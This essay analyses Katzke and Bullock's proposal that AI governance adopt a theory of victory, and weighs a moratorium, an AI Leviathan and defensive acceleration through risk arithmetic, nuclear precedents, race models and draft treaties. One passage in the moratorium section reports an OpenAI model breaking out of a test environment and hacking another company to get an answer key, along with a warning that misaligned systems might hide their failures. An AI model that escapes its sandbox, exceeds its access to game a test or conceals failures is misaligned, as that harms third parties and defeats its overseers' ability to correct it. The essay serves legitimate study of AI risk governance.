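# "AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory": a moratorium, an AI Leviathan and defensive acceleration as end states

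## What does the essay ask of AI governance, and what does it assume?

In June 2024, Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock of the think tank Convergence Analysis published *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory* on the discussion sites LessWrong and the EA Forum. They argued that people in AI governance should say what success would look like and how they expect to reach it. AI governance is the work of shaping the norms, laws, policies and institutions that affect how people build and use AI. Part of the field, including Convergence Analysis, studies existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Katzke and Bullock compared three candidates for success without choosing between them: a moratorium (an internationally enforced ban on AI development beyond a set threshold), an "AI Leviathan" (a single well-controlled AI system, or an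 agency equipped with one, with the power to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI) and defensive acceleration, or d/acc (developing protective technologies faster than harmful ones).

The essay grew out of work on scenario planning, a family of methods for testing a plan against several possible futures instead of a single forecast. Katzke (2024) had made the case for these methods that February in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*. Forecasting AI had gone badly. Experts in a large survey disagreed widely and changed their answers with the wording of the question. In a long tournament on existential risks, specialists and experienced forecasters debated for months without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Katzke proposed working instead with strategic parameters, the uncertain features of the world on which the best strategy depends. Examples are the time left until transformative AI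 (TAI, meaning AI whose effect on society is at least comparable to that of the industrial revolution) and the difficulty of alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. A scenario assigns a value to every parameter. Three timelines and three levels of difficulty make nine scenarios, few enough to think through one at a time, but a study by Kilian and colleagues used 14 parameters, which produced 15,116,544 scenarios.

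A planner needs a measure of success to judge a strategy within a scenario. Katzke offered threat models, which describe routes to catastrophe, and theories of victory, which describe routes to averting it. Katzke also noted that researchers had written far less about theories of victory. Convergence Analysis later described the scenario work as the direct basis of the June essay.

### A term from military strategy

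In *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* (2020), Brad Roberts, a former US defence official, starts from a dictionary definition of a theory of victory as, at its simplest, a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy. War colleges teach strategy as the matching of ends, ways and means. Roberts objects that a strategy can match all three without explaining why its actions should produce the intended outcome. A theory of victory supplies that explanation, and without one, Roberts argues, a strategy is only "a loose collection of initiatives and misplaced hope". Once planners write the theory down, others can challenge it, for instance in wargames.

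The term "theory of victory" was used in AI governance before Convergence adopted it. Maas (2022), in *Strategic perspectives on long-term AI governance*, set out to map 15 outlooks within the field and give each one's assumptions, historical analogies, recommended actions and theory of victory. A later literature review, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, kept a "broad theory of victory" as one component of what it called a strategic approach. Both works use the phrase to describe what people in the field already believe, sometimes loosely.

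Katzke and Bullock argue that AI governance needs a theory of victory, which combines an endgame with a strategy for reaching it. An endgame is a state of existential security, in which the existential risk from AI has become negligible and stays so indefinitely, or at least for as long as people need to plan the future carefully.

### One goal or a list of dangers

Katzke and Bullock think it is easier to bring about one outcome than to avoid several. Discussions of AI risk usually begin with a list of dangers, and governance then becomes the job of preventing each one. Katzke lists deliberate misuse, competitive pressure between companies or states, accidents in complex systems, and AI systems whose goals diverge from those of their operators. Katzke and Bullock illustrate the two approaches with chess, where a beginner can either learn to avoid each opening trap separately or learn the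 London System, an arrangement of pieces that a player can set up without thinking much about the opponent's moves.

The essay relies mainly on a chess example to argue for a positive goal, because it contains no case of a policy field that did better after adopting one. The example makes the argument look stronger than it is, since players know what the London System looks like and have long experience of how it holds up, whereas nobody has seen existential security. The essay also defines a secure state of the world as one where the risks from misuse, competition, accidents and uncontrolled systems are all negligible, so anyone checking a proposed endgame still has to go through the list of risks. The positive framing probably helps most in judging whether the separate remedies fit together.

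Katzke and Bullock have a stronger point on that question. A measure against one danger may worsen another, and organisations may be pursuing incompatible endgames without noticing. They give no worked example, but a commenter on the LessWrong copy supplied one, arguing that many steps towards defensive acceleration hinder an AI Leviathan and that people should stop taking them. Groups can avoid such conflicts without agreeing on a single plan. Maas had already distinguished strategic consensus from strategic coherence, in which groups hold different plans but do not undermine each other's work.

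In practice, the essay asks people in AI governance to make their preferred theories of victory explicit "and, when appropriate ...". The qualification matters because a government that planned to build TAI first and then forbid it to everyone else would have good reason to keep its plan secret.

### The criteria

Katzke and Bullock require an endgame to be secure and to preserve optionality, which is humanity's continued ability to change course afterwards. Optionality is lost through lock-in, when nobody can change a set of values or institutions any longer. A world dictatorship that kept AI risk near zero for ever would therefore fail the second requirement. They would also reject a mediocre future with no way out, and they want room for a "long reflection" in which people work out what relationship with AI they want. Their endgame only keeps a good future available, and they don't describe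 what that future would be.

A strategy must be plausible and must prescribe action. Persuading every major AI company to stop at once, voluntarily, isn't plausible, and hoping that an unforeseen technical barrier halts progress prescribes no action. Some earlier proposals have the second problem. Hobbhahn and colleagues listed six ways the arrival of transformative AI might go well, and Katzke called one of them, that alignment turns out much easier than expected, "more of a hope than a plan of action". A list by Räuker and Aird is harder to judge. In one of its five entries, humanity reduces risk in many different ways, keeps its institutions competent and muddles through. This prescribes plenty of action but no particular endgame.

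The whole theory must also be robust, meaning that it satisfies the other criteria in every plausible scenario. A single plan is unlikely to do this, so Katzke and Bullock allow a theory to prescribe different endgames and strategies for different scenarios. They do not work out these prescriptions for their own three candidates. This allowance makes the criterion much easier to meet in principle, but planners can use such a theory only if they can tell in time which scenario they are in, and the scenario work began from the finding that experts forecast AI poorly. Katzke had conceded that when a strategy works in only some scenarios, planners must still judge which scenarios are more likely.

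In the meantime, "AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory" favours measures that serve several theories of victory at once, such as raising public awareness of AI risk and building up governance organisations. If few such measures exist, it is open to going "all in" on one theory or a small compatible group. Advanced AI might help against nuclear, biological and climate risks, so if two theories reduce AI risk equally, the essay prefers the one that brings those benefits sooner.

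### How small is negligible?

Katzke and Bullock argue that continual risk management, in which risk never becomes negligible, is not enough for existential risk, because any non-negligible level of it makes catastrophe all but certain given enough time. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* every year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The expected time to failure, or average wait until the catastrophe, is 1/*p* years.

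| Yearly risk | Expected time to failure | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 100 years | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.33%, constant | 300 years | 28% | 96% |
| 0.1%, constant | 1,000 years | 10% | 63% |
| 0.0001%, constant | 1 million years | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1%, shrinking by 5% each year | no finite average | 18% | 18% |

The essay requires an expected time to failure of "several hundreds or thousands of years". An expected time of 1,000 years meets this standard but leaves about a 10% chance of catastrophe each century, and 300 years leaves a 28% chance. Few people would call either risk negligible, and the essay's reply to the continual-process objection counts against both. These figures fit only the weaker half of the essay's definition, security for long enough to plan. Read that way, the standard makes sense, but it describes a waiting period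 in which humanity would have to find something safer.

Katzke's February post was stricter. It required a theory of victory to be "sustainable", with the yearly risk continuing to fall. If the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the yearly figures (1%, 0.95%, 0.9025% and so on) add up to 1% ÷ 0.05, or 20%. The chance of at least one catastrophe over all time is slightly lower, about 18%. Just over half of the sum falls in the first fourteen years, so a falling rate does little to protect a generation that starts with a high one. In June, "AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory" made the decline optional by requiring an endgame to keep risk negligible, "or further reduced", over a very long time.

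A falling annual risk does not guarantee a limit on the total risk either. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. The sum of these risks grows without bound, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Yet the chance that it has happened within a million years is only about 13%, less than in the 5% case. The risk within a period that people can plan for is therefore a better guide to how dangerous a future is than whether catastrophe is eventually certain.

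A reader who commented on the February post came close to this view. The reader agreed that a risk of 1% a year was utterly unacceptable but saw no need for the risk to keep falling. A constant rate would be enough if it meant many millions of years between failures, because resources would then be better spent on other projects. The reader thought the real difficulty was reaching a low rate at all. Katzke accepted the millions of years as an alternative but questioned the claim about difficulty, suggesting that nuclear risk may have been acceptably low at some point, perhaps after the fall of the Soviet Union, provided that it kept falling, which it didn't. Both were discussing a standard at least a thousand times stricter than the 1,000-year figure that the June essay accepts.

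People could not tell from experience which row of the table their world was in. The essay was published 79 years after the bombing of Hiroshima. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of getting through 79 years unharmed is 45%, so a long quiet spell is weak evidence of security.

### Four comparisons with nuclear weapons

Katzke and Bullock take nuclear weapons as the richest precedent for a new technology that threatens humanity's future, but they do not consider it a success. Mutually assured destruction, the threat that any nuclear attack would bring ruinous retaliation, protects the world only to the extent that leaders act rationally, so it does not provide existential security. Katzke and Bullock draw most of the assumptions behind their three candidate end states from four comparisons between nuclear weapons and TAI.

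The essay assumes that nuclear weapons and TAI both give whoever controls them a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others, and that this prospect starts races. The history it presents makes the assumption doubtful for nuclear weapons. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and the essay hedges by crediting it with "at least the threat of" such an advantage. Einstein, whom the essay quotes, pointed out that no military leader thought the bomb could force a Russian surrender without a costly ground invasion. For TAI, the assumption is a prediction. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) later used the same premise to argue against racing. It argues that if superintelligent AI would confer a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, then a race raises the risk of great power war, of losing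 control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy.

"AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory" argues that nuclear weapons threaten humanity only if someone uses them intentionally, whereas loss of control is a major threat with a superintelligent system. Some Manhattan Project scientists speculated that a detonation might ignite the atmosphere, but this proved unfounded, and a state that builds a bomb need not fear that it will slip out of the state's control. Depending on how likely loss of control is, building transformative AI may be against a state's own interest even if it would give the state a decisive advantage. Rivals therefore have a selfish reason for restraint that they never had with nuclear weapons, but only if they believe the danger is real.

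Unlike a nuclear weapon, which has one purpose, TAI would be useful for medicine and economic growth as well as for attack. People would therefore want it even in a world without rivals, which makes the case for giving it up harder to make. Because TAI would be general-purpose, it might also shift the offence-defence balance (how easy it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm) towards defence. Defensive acceleration depends on this possibility and has no nuclear counterpart, since a nuclear weapon cannot stop another that is already on its way.

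Building nuclear weapons takes the resources of a state, and inspectors and satellites have some chance of detecting the work. "AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory" predicts that the first transformative AI (TAI) systems will also come from states or large companies, because training costs had already reached hundreds of millions of dollars by 2024. But anyone who steals a trained model can copy it, and some developers publish theirs. A reader on the EA Forum thought this would make any monopoly impossible to keep, since Soviet spies at Los Alamos had helped to end the American nuclear monopoly and no computer network is secure against a determined attacker. A reply defending the essay argued that the Soviet Union still needed several years to build a bomb after the thefts, and that a country with TAI could plausibly use it to keep out spies who lacked it. That reply again depends on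 TAI giving a decisive advantage, and the defence against theft would be weaker if the lead turned out to be small.

### Does the idea work outside war?

The same reader rejected the whole approach, arguing that theories of victory come from studying what has failed in warfare and that AI has no such record.

This is doubtful as a description of military thought. In *Theory of Victory*, Bartholomees (2008), a professor at the US Army War College, complained that after centuries of writing on how to win wars, the profession still lacked even a rudimentary theory of what winning is, although it had many failures to study. Nuclear strategy is a better test, because strategists had no past wars between nuclear powers to learn from. In *Nuclear Strategy*, Gray (1979) called for a theory of victory for such a war, warning that if deterrence failed, a president would have to surrender or go ahead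 without a clear strategy. Like Katzke and Bullock, Gray held that without a picture of the desired ending there are no grounds for choosing the means.

So people can build such a theory without past cases, but it is less clear whether they can build a reliable one. In 1945 Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States use its temporary superiority to impose disarmament, and expected that any wars this required would be brief. Einstein also considered preventive war, but thought that even the easiest victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and its population decimated. No past experience could show which of them was right. Gray's proposal fared little better than Russell's. According to Arms Control Wonk's *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?*, the Nixon administration had already replaced victory with "sufficiency" as its yardstick, and the idea that victory was possible revived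 under Reagan. Roberts reports that a near taboo on linking victory with nuclear weapons persists. The objection doesn't show that AI cannot have a theory of victory, but it is a fair warning against trusting one that nobody has been able to try.

Roberts's account raises another difficulty with borrowing the term from military strategy. Roberts defends the word "victory" for militarised, zero-sum conflicts but accepts "theory of success" for national strategies that seldom aim to defeat anyone, and most AI governance falls into the second group. Clausewitz counted the enemy's open admission of defeat among the elements of a victory, but AI governance has no single enemy who could admit defeat. Its endgame would also have to hold against companies and states that do not yet exist.

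## Could a worldwide moratorium be the end state?

A moratorium would remove the risk from the most dangerous AI by preventing anyone from building it. In the version Katzke and Bullock describe, the ban has no end date, and states enforce it by controlling the computing power developers need.

Katzke and Bullock take the case for a ban from the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. Aguirre argued that companies might build superhuman general-purpose AI within a few years, with consequences ranging from severe disruption to human extinction. He thought weaker systems, which stay inside his "gate", would offer nearly all the benefits people want, and that good governance could manage the disruption they caused. If some benefits turned out to need superhuman AI, people could build it later, after establishing that it was safe, but they probably could not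 go back once it existed.

In TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed what a ban would require. It would have to be worldwide and indefinite, with no exemption for governments or armed forces. States would close the large computer clusters where companies train their most powerful models, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power of any training run, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. They would also have to be willing to bomb a data centre in a country outside the agreement, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. In notes added days later, Yudkowsky granted that this was extraordinary, since most treaties bind only their signatories, and cited Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. Yudkowsky did not expect any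 government to adopt the proposal.

Katzke and Bullock rate a moratorium highly as an end state because it is secure for as long as it holds and keeps options open, since people could lift it once they had safeguards they trusted. They are more doubtful about the strategy for reaching it. Developers who fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage have a reason to cheat, and advanced AI would be valuable even without rivals. A ban would also need international institutions with real control over computing power, and the world has never managed coordination on that scale. They still call the strategy plausible and prescriptive.

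A moratorium would work only for as long as it held, which might not be long enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to a later proposal, points out that the START and New START treaties limited American and Soviet, later Russian, nuclear arsenals for a few decades before lapsing in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. An agreement with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has an expected life of 50 years. A ban that lasted about that long would fall well short of the several hundred years that Katzke and Bullock ask for. Its collapse would restart the race, though that would not itself be the catastrophe, and the ban could still give people time to find something better.

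### The nuclear and climate record

During the Second World War, Niels Bohr tried to bring the United States and the Soviet Union to an understanding before an arms race began. President Roosevelt was interested but deferred to Winston Churchill, whose meeting with Bohr went badly. After the war, Einstein called for a federal world government that would start without the Soviet bloc if necessary and leave membership open to it. He reasoned that a Soviet refusal would make things no worse than they already were. Even Edward Teller, later known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, argued for world government at one point.

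Katzke and Bullock think there was a real opportunity in those years. Nuclear weapons did not threaten humanity's survival until both sides had hydrogen bombs and large arsenals, so an agreement reached after Hiroshima could still have been in time. Nuclear weapons were also easier to control than AI, because few scientists would have wanted to work on a single-purpose weapon in peacetime. The failure to control them despite these advantages is discouraging for efforts to control AI.

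Katzke and Bullock judge nuclear non-proliferation largely successful since the end of the Cold War, with North Korea as the exception, though they leave out Pakistan, which first tested a bomb in 1998. Disarmament has been less successful, although the nuclear powers stopped testing ever larger bombs and cut their combined stockpile. Katzke and Bullock also consider fossil fuels, because computing power might likewise be a resource that is dangerous when everyone uses it freely. Coordination on fossil fuels has mostly failed. They take some comfort from a decline in carbon dioxide emissions that they credit to renewable energy, but worldwide emissions were still rising when their essay appeared.

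"AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory" doubts that even the successes of nuclear and climate governance would carry over to AI. Humanity survived the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which turned world opinion against nuclear weapons. Climate change builds up slowly enough for experts to reach agreement and for engineers to develop alternatives. But humanity might not survive the first AI disaster.

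That argument assumes that no smaller disasters will come first, and events have weakened that assumption. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo described an OpenAI model that used unknown software flaws to break out of a test environment and hack another company in search of an answer key. People can learn from an incident like this, although it did far less damage than the bombing of Hiroshima. But Kokotajlo warns that a capable, misaligned system might hide its failures until it was too late to correct them.

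### Better algorithms and home computers

A reader of the LessWrong copy argued that a lasting ban would have to reach far beyond data centres. Algorithms keep improving, so the same computer can do more each year, and eventually a laptop or phone might be enough to run something dangerous. Governments would then have to control, confiscate or destroy every such device. Someone replied that this depends on how far algorithms can improve. If physical limits or enforcement stop their progress, regulators need to control only computers above a certain size. The reader agreed that progress must end somewhere, but expected most experts to think that a powerful model could in theory run on one laptop. The reader favoured an AI Leviathan for the long run, but called an openly temporary ban, with heavy spending on alignment research, a reasonable plan, and thought that controlling data centres alone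 might be enough for 10 or 20 years.

Recent rates of progress make even that look optimistic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10²⁴ arithmetic operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. After ten years, the same result would need about 59,000 times less computation than today. Progress also comes in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought nearly two years' worth at once.

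For now, people are unlikely to evade a moratorium by training frontier models on phones and laptops. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports an estimate that training one such model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers linked together, which nobody could arrange in secret. But a tenfold gain in efficiency would cut that to 1% or less. Limits on hardware would therefore work only for a limited time, and how long depends mainly on whether governments also slow research into algorithms.

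### Would states race anyway?

Critics of a moratorium often say that states will race whatever they sign. They have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does, so both defect and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly every mental task, creates a trust dilemma instead. Each side would rather cooperate, and defects only if it expects the other to. With state A's payoff first in each cell, their illustration looks like this:

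| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A should therefore do whatever it expects B to do. If a lone racer got 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Each state would race regardless of what it expected the other to do, and both would end up with 1.

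Katzke and Futerman give the lone racer such a low payoff because they see dangers even in winning. A rival that could steal the technology would keep pace, and one that could not might attack the data centres before the project finished. AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved suddenly, which would leave the least time to work out how to control it. Whoever commanded a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it at home. All this holds only under the racers' own assumptions, which Katzke and Futerman adopt for the sake of argument.

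The payoffs also determine how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Suppose A believes that B will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is then worth 10*q* to A, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so A should hold back if *q* is above one ninth. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But their illustration gives a state that holds back while its rival races only one point less than a state in a mutual race, even though they assume it would be at the rival's mercy. If the payoff for holding back alone were −10 instead of 0, A would need to be 58% confident that B would hold back.

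Another example in the paper shows why trust matters. In it, an American government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build. An inspection system that lowered its estimate of the Chinese risk to below 10% would reverse the decision.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a ban on superintelligence would be easier to police than a treaty on AI in general. They draw on arms control research, which suggests that treaties work best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy. They expect AI in general to meet neither condition. A superintelligence project, however, would need enormous data centres, and nothing in the economy would depend on it yet. They admit that more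 efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make it harder to police. They also think that fear of war would deter cheating without the airstrikes that Yudkowsky proposed, provided that leaders understand the danger and act rationally.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad the danger must look before restraint serves a state's own interest. Aguirre is one of the co-authors. In their model two states each choose to race, with a 15% chance that a winning racer loses control of its AI, or to pause and make sure of safety. The cost of losing control, *C*, counts in units of the benefit of winning safely. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). A third quantity, *σ*, stands for uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and a higher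 value makes the winner harder to predict. Their formulas give the following thresholds for two equally capable states:

| *W* | *σ* | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause, whatever the other does, if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the states face a trust dilemma. A smaller prize for the winner and greater uncertainty both make restraint easier. A state that is well ahead may pause even while the other races, and the state behind may race because cutting corners is its only chance of winning.

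These thresholds are low for anyone who takes extinction seriously, since most people would consider it more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But the model's "pause" is much milder than a moratorium. A pausing state keeps developing AI safely and, in the table's first row, still has an 18% chance of beating an equally capable racer. If both states pause, one eventually wins without any risk. The results therefore support a careful slowdown that ends in safe superintelligence, but provide little evidence for or against an indefinite ban.

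Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but they think the room is growing because experts, voters and governments are increasingly worried about losing control of AI. Their evidence of changing opinion is stronger than their evidence of government action. One of their main examples of government action is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

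### Two draft agreements

Katzke and Bullock left open where the threshold should lie and how anyone would check it. Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement in November 2025 that fills in these details. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that recommends a deal called Plan A. Both proposals begin with the United States and China and bring in other countries later.

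| | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | No training run above 10²⁴ operations; official approval and monitoring from 10²² | A capability ceiling that both countries raise together, with a halt at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s |
| Verification | No more than 16 leading AI chips (about $500,000 worth) outside monitored sites; interviews with researchers; whistleblowers | Joint audits of chip factories and data centres; publication of training methods |
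| Condition for lifting limits | Alignment research with years of success behind it, agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse | A solution to alignment, which the scenario places around 2040 |

MIRI's limit on training computation is lower than what companies had already used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Because better algorithms would soon make a fixed limit ineffective, the draft also bans research that advances general AI or helps violators escape detection. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no way to avoid it. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a deal between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple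 of years.

Both plans rely on chip production being concentrated. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, so only a few firms need to cooperate. But counting operations may not be enough. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, knowing a model's total training computation is not sufficient to rule out secret development.

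Plan A treats a long standstill as a danger in itself. It expects investigators to find 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan calculates that a country using the missing 1.5% for a secret project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Cheaper training and the possible breakdown of the deal also limit the time available, so the plan keeps AI advancing and uses expert-level systems to work on alignment. Rodriguez and Cox report that the halt can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. If the deal fails, each side can destroy the computing power the other has added since signing, for instance through remote switches or by placing new data centres in third countries.

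The two plans disagree most about how to handle research. MIRI would restrict dangerous research, whereas Plan A would slow algorithmic progress but publish the methods, so that outsiders can spot unsafe work and no company gains a secret lead. In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader objected that publication might spread a method for building superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted only vetted American and Chinese researchers to share such knowledge. Someone else asked what would then stop either government from using the method in secret. Nobody in the exchange had a good answer, and the problem affects any moratorium that lasts long enough for hardware to stop being a constraint.

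Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it or something similar at 5–20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. One political obstacle is that the plan lets China catch up. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions that would attract Beijing are the ones Washington is least likely to accept, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Verification can show that both sides are keeping a deal, but it can't settle what each side gets from it. The trust-dilemma model also leaves out this question, because its table has only one way to cooperate and gives both states the same reward for it.

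### Governments and companies in late 2026

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to anything like these drafts. In testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers want AI to spread through industry and public services and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. China might therefore give up little by accepting a ban on superintelligence, but a government that doubts superintelligence is coming has little reason to open its data centres to American inspectors. The two governments have a dialogue on AI, and the think tank IFP has urged Washington to use it to prepare verification measures.

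The US government has taken narrower steps. Astral Codex Ten reports that in January 2026, as part of a policy on selling certain chips to China, the government required AI chipmakers to identify their customers and vouch for the security of their premises. It later banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable for a time over fears of hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back once Anthropic promised more safeguards. These measures show that officials can track chips and hold back a model, but neither limits how capable AI may become.

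AI companies have moved further towards a slowdown than towards a ban. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that about 1,000 of their employees had signed a petition calling for governments to be able to slow AI development and coordinate the slowdown internationally, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed the petition. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

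## Could advanced AI itself keep the world safe?

A moratorium is difficult mostly because governments have to police one another. In Katzke and Bullock's other two end states, an AI Leviathan and defensive acceleration, people build transformative AI (TAI) and use it for protection. Both require developers to control TAI, a problem that a moratorium postpones.

### Two routes to an AI Leviathan

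The name "AI Leviathan" comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people escape constant war by submitting to a single sovereign. An AI Leviathan would get its power from a monopoly on TAI. One developer might reach TAI first and impose its monopoly on everyone else, by force or by what the essay calls "superintelligent diplomacy". Or several developers who fear a world of rival TAIs might set up a joint enforcer. One commenter on the essay thought a few rivals could keep the peace through good relations or mutual deterrence. Someone replied that the rivals would keep racing, so the balance would last only a few years.

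Katzke and Bullock compare the first-mover route to a plan in Bertrand Russell's 1945 essay *The Bomb and Civilization*. Russell wanted an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. It would control all uranium, take over every existing bomb and bomb factory, and keep enough troops to guard them. The United States would first force every country that refused to join a close military alliance and share military secrets to disarm.

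Russell's strategy stops short of his end state. The authority needs the American bombs too, but once everyone else has disarmed, nobody can make the United States hand them over. A company or government with a monopoly on TAI would also be tempted to keep it. It might not need the ground invasion that put Einstein off preventive war, but it could have less time to act. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, whereas Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to catch up about six months into an American pause.

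In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a joint enforcer. Bostrom argues that an outside agency could enforce treaties on rival states' vital security interests only if it were a singleton, a power with no equal anywhere. The parties would create this enforcer after superintelligence has arrived. They may be superintelligent themselves by then, which would improve their odds of designing an enforcer that stays under control and serves them all. But they must first survive building superintelligence, and their pact offers no protection during that race. An earlier pact could protect them, but it would face the same distrust as a moratorium, and the parties would also have to agree on the enforcer's goals.

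### Could anyone keep the monopoly?

The EA Forum reader who cited the spies at Los Alamos added that much of China's recent technology began with industrial espionage. The reply defending the essay also pointed out that Russell's plan never relied on secrecy, because the United States would have used threats to stop other countries from building bombs, whatever their spies had learned.

The point about threats applies better to nuclear weapons than to AI. Stolen designs did not give the Soviet Union any plutonium, so it still had to build large plants that another country could threaten. Someone who steals a trained model needs only enough computers to run it. The reply also relies on TAI to keep out spies, which it can't do before it exists. A monopoly would be most exposed in the months before its owner finished building TAI, when a rival might steal a system nearly as good.

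### Lock-in and the "bounded" Leviathan

In the series *AI and Leviathan*, Samuel Hammond uses the term for an outcome to avoid. Hammond thinks advanced AI could push liberal democracy into state collapse or into a global singleton that keeps order through mass surveillance and social credit scores. Hammond argues for a "bounded leviathan" that people can still control.

Human control over a Leviathan would let people change course later. If the makers of an unbounded Leviathan got something wrong, people might never be able to correct it. But Katzke and Bullock warn that human control could weaken enforcement, because malicious or unwise people could exploit it. Requiring many governments to approve any change would help prevent anyone from seizing the controls, but it would also make mistakes harder to fix.

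Katzke and Bullock leave open who should build a Leviathan, when and how it should receive its powers, what humanity's collective interests are, and how to make sure the Leviathan represents those interests. They still consider the strategy prescriptive because it calls for a single actor to develop well-controlled TAI and use it to enforce the rules. But every company and government in the race could take that advice as meant for itself, and if several did, they would make the race worse.

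The LessWrong reader who favoured a Leviathan wanted humanity to expand beyond Earth, and thought a moratorium would either have to end before people could settle other worlds or eventually fail as control lapsed. This is a reason to want a Leviathan eventually, but not to build one soon.

### When is a Leviathan worth the risk?

Katzke and Bullock conclude that a Leviathan isn't worth it if the first TAI is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a Leviathan.

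The rule is flawed because it compares one plan's chance of failure with the other's chance of success. It should compare *p* with 1 − *m*, the chance that the moratorium fails. Suppose *p* is 0.3 and *m* is 0.2. The rule counts against the Leviathan, even though the Leviathan would succeed 70% of the time and the moratorium only 20%. If *p* is instead 0.5 and *m* is 0.9, the rule no longer counts against the Leviathan, even though the moratorium is now much safer.

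Even the corrected rule treats every failed moratorium as a catastrophe. If the world survives a failed moratorium with probability *s*, the moratorium path succeeds with probability *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*. With the first pair of numbers, that gives:

| Chance of surviving a failed moratorium (*s*) | Success of the moratorium path | Success of the Leviathan path |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 70% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% |
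| 62.5% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% | 76% | 70% |
| 90% | 92% | 70% |

The row where *s* is 70% covers the case in which a failed moratorium returns the world to where it started, with someone building TAI at the same 30% risk. In that case, trying the moratorium first does no harm. On these assumptions, going straight to a Leviathan is better only if a failed moratorium leaves the world worse off than before. That could happen if careful developers stopped while cheats carried on, or if the collapse set off a more hurried race. But years of alignment research during the ban could also make TAI safer to build.

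These figures count bad goals as certain catastrophe and good goals as success, even if the Leviathan's owners use it to set up a permanent dictatorship. If that happened with one well-behaved Leviathan in five, the 70% would fall to 56%, and the moratorium path would match it if *s* were only 45%. The figures also treat surviving a failed moratorium as equivalent to existential security, which makes the moratorium look better than it should. The choice still depends mainly on what follows a failed moratorium, which Katzke and Bullock do not discuss.

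### Defensive acceleration

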